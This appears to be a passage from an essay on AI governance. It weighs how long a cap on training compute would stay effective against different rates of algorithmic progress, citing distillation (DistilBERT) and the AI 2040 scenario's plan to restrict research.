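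Whether that second restriction is needed depends on how fast models trained at the cap improve. If they improve threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a present-day run of 10^26 after 4.2 years. Patel and Han's small models improved 1.9-fold a year from better recipes and data together, and at that rate it would take 7.2 years. At Byrnes's figure of 30% a year for core algorithms, it would take about 18 years. Forethought concludes that if most gains depend on scale, a cap would last longer than its supporters fear, and they would have less reason to police research.

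That conclusion is sound for pretraining architectures but weaker for everything else. Patel and Han's largest gains came from data, at a scale far below the cap, and it is still unknown how much reinforcement learning for reasoning depends on scale. Existing large models could also teach smaller ones. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that learned from the larger BERT and kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

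Scale-dependence has the opposite implication for plans that restrict research while compute keeps growing. *AI 2040*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, would let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts this would work, because larger runs make the best methods easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the transformer until now, even a badly built one might beat the LSTM by a factor of 100 at today's scale, so a researcher would need little skill to notice the advantage.
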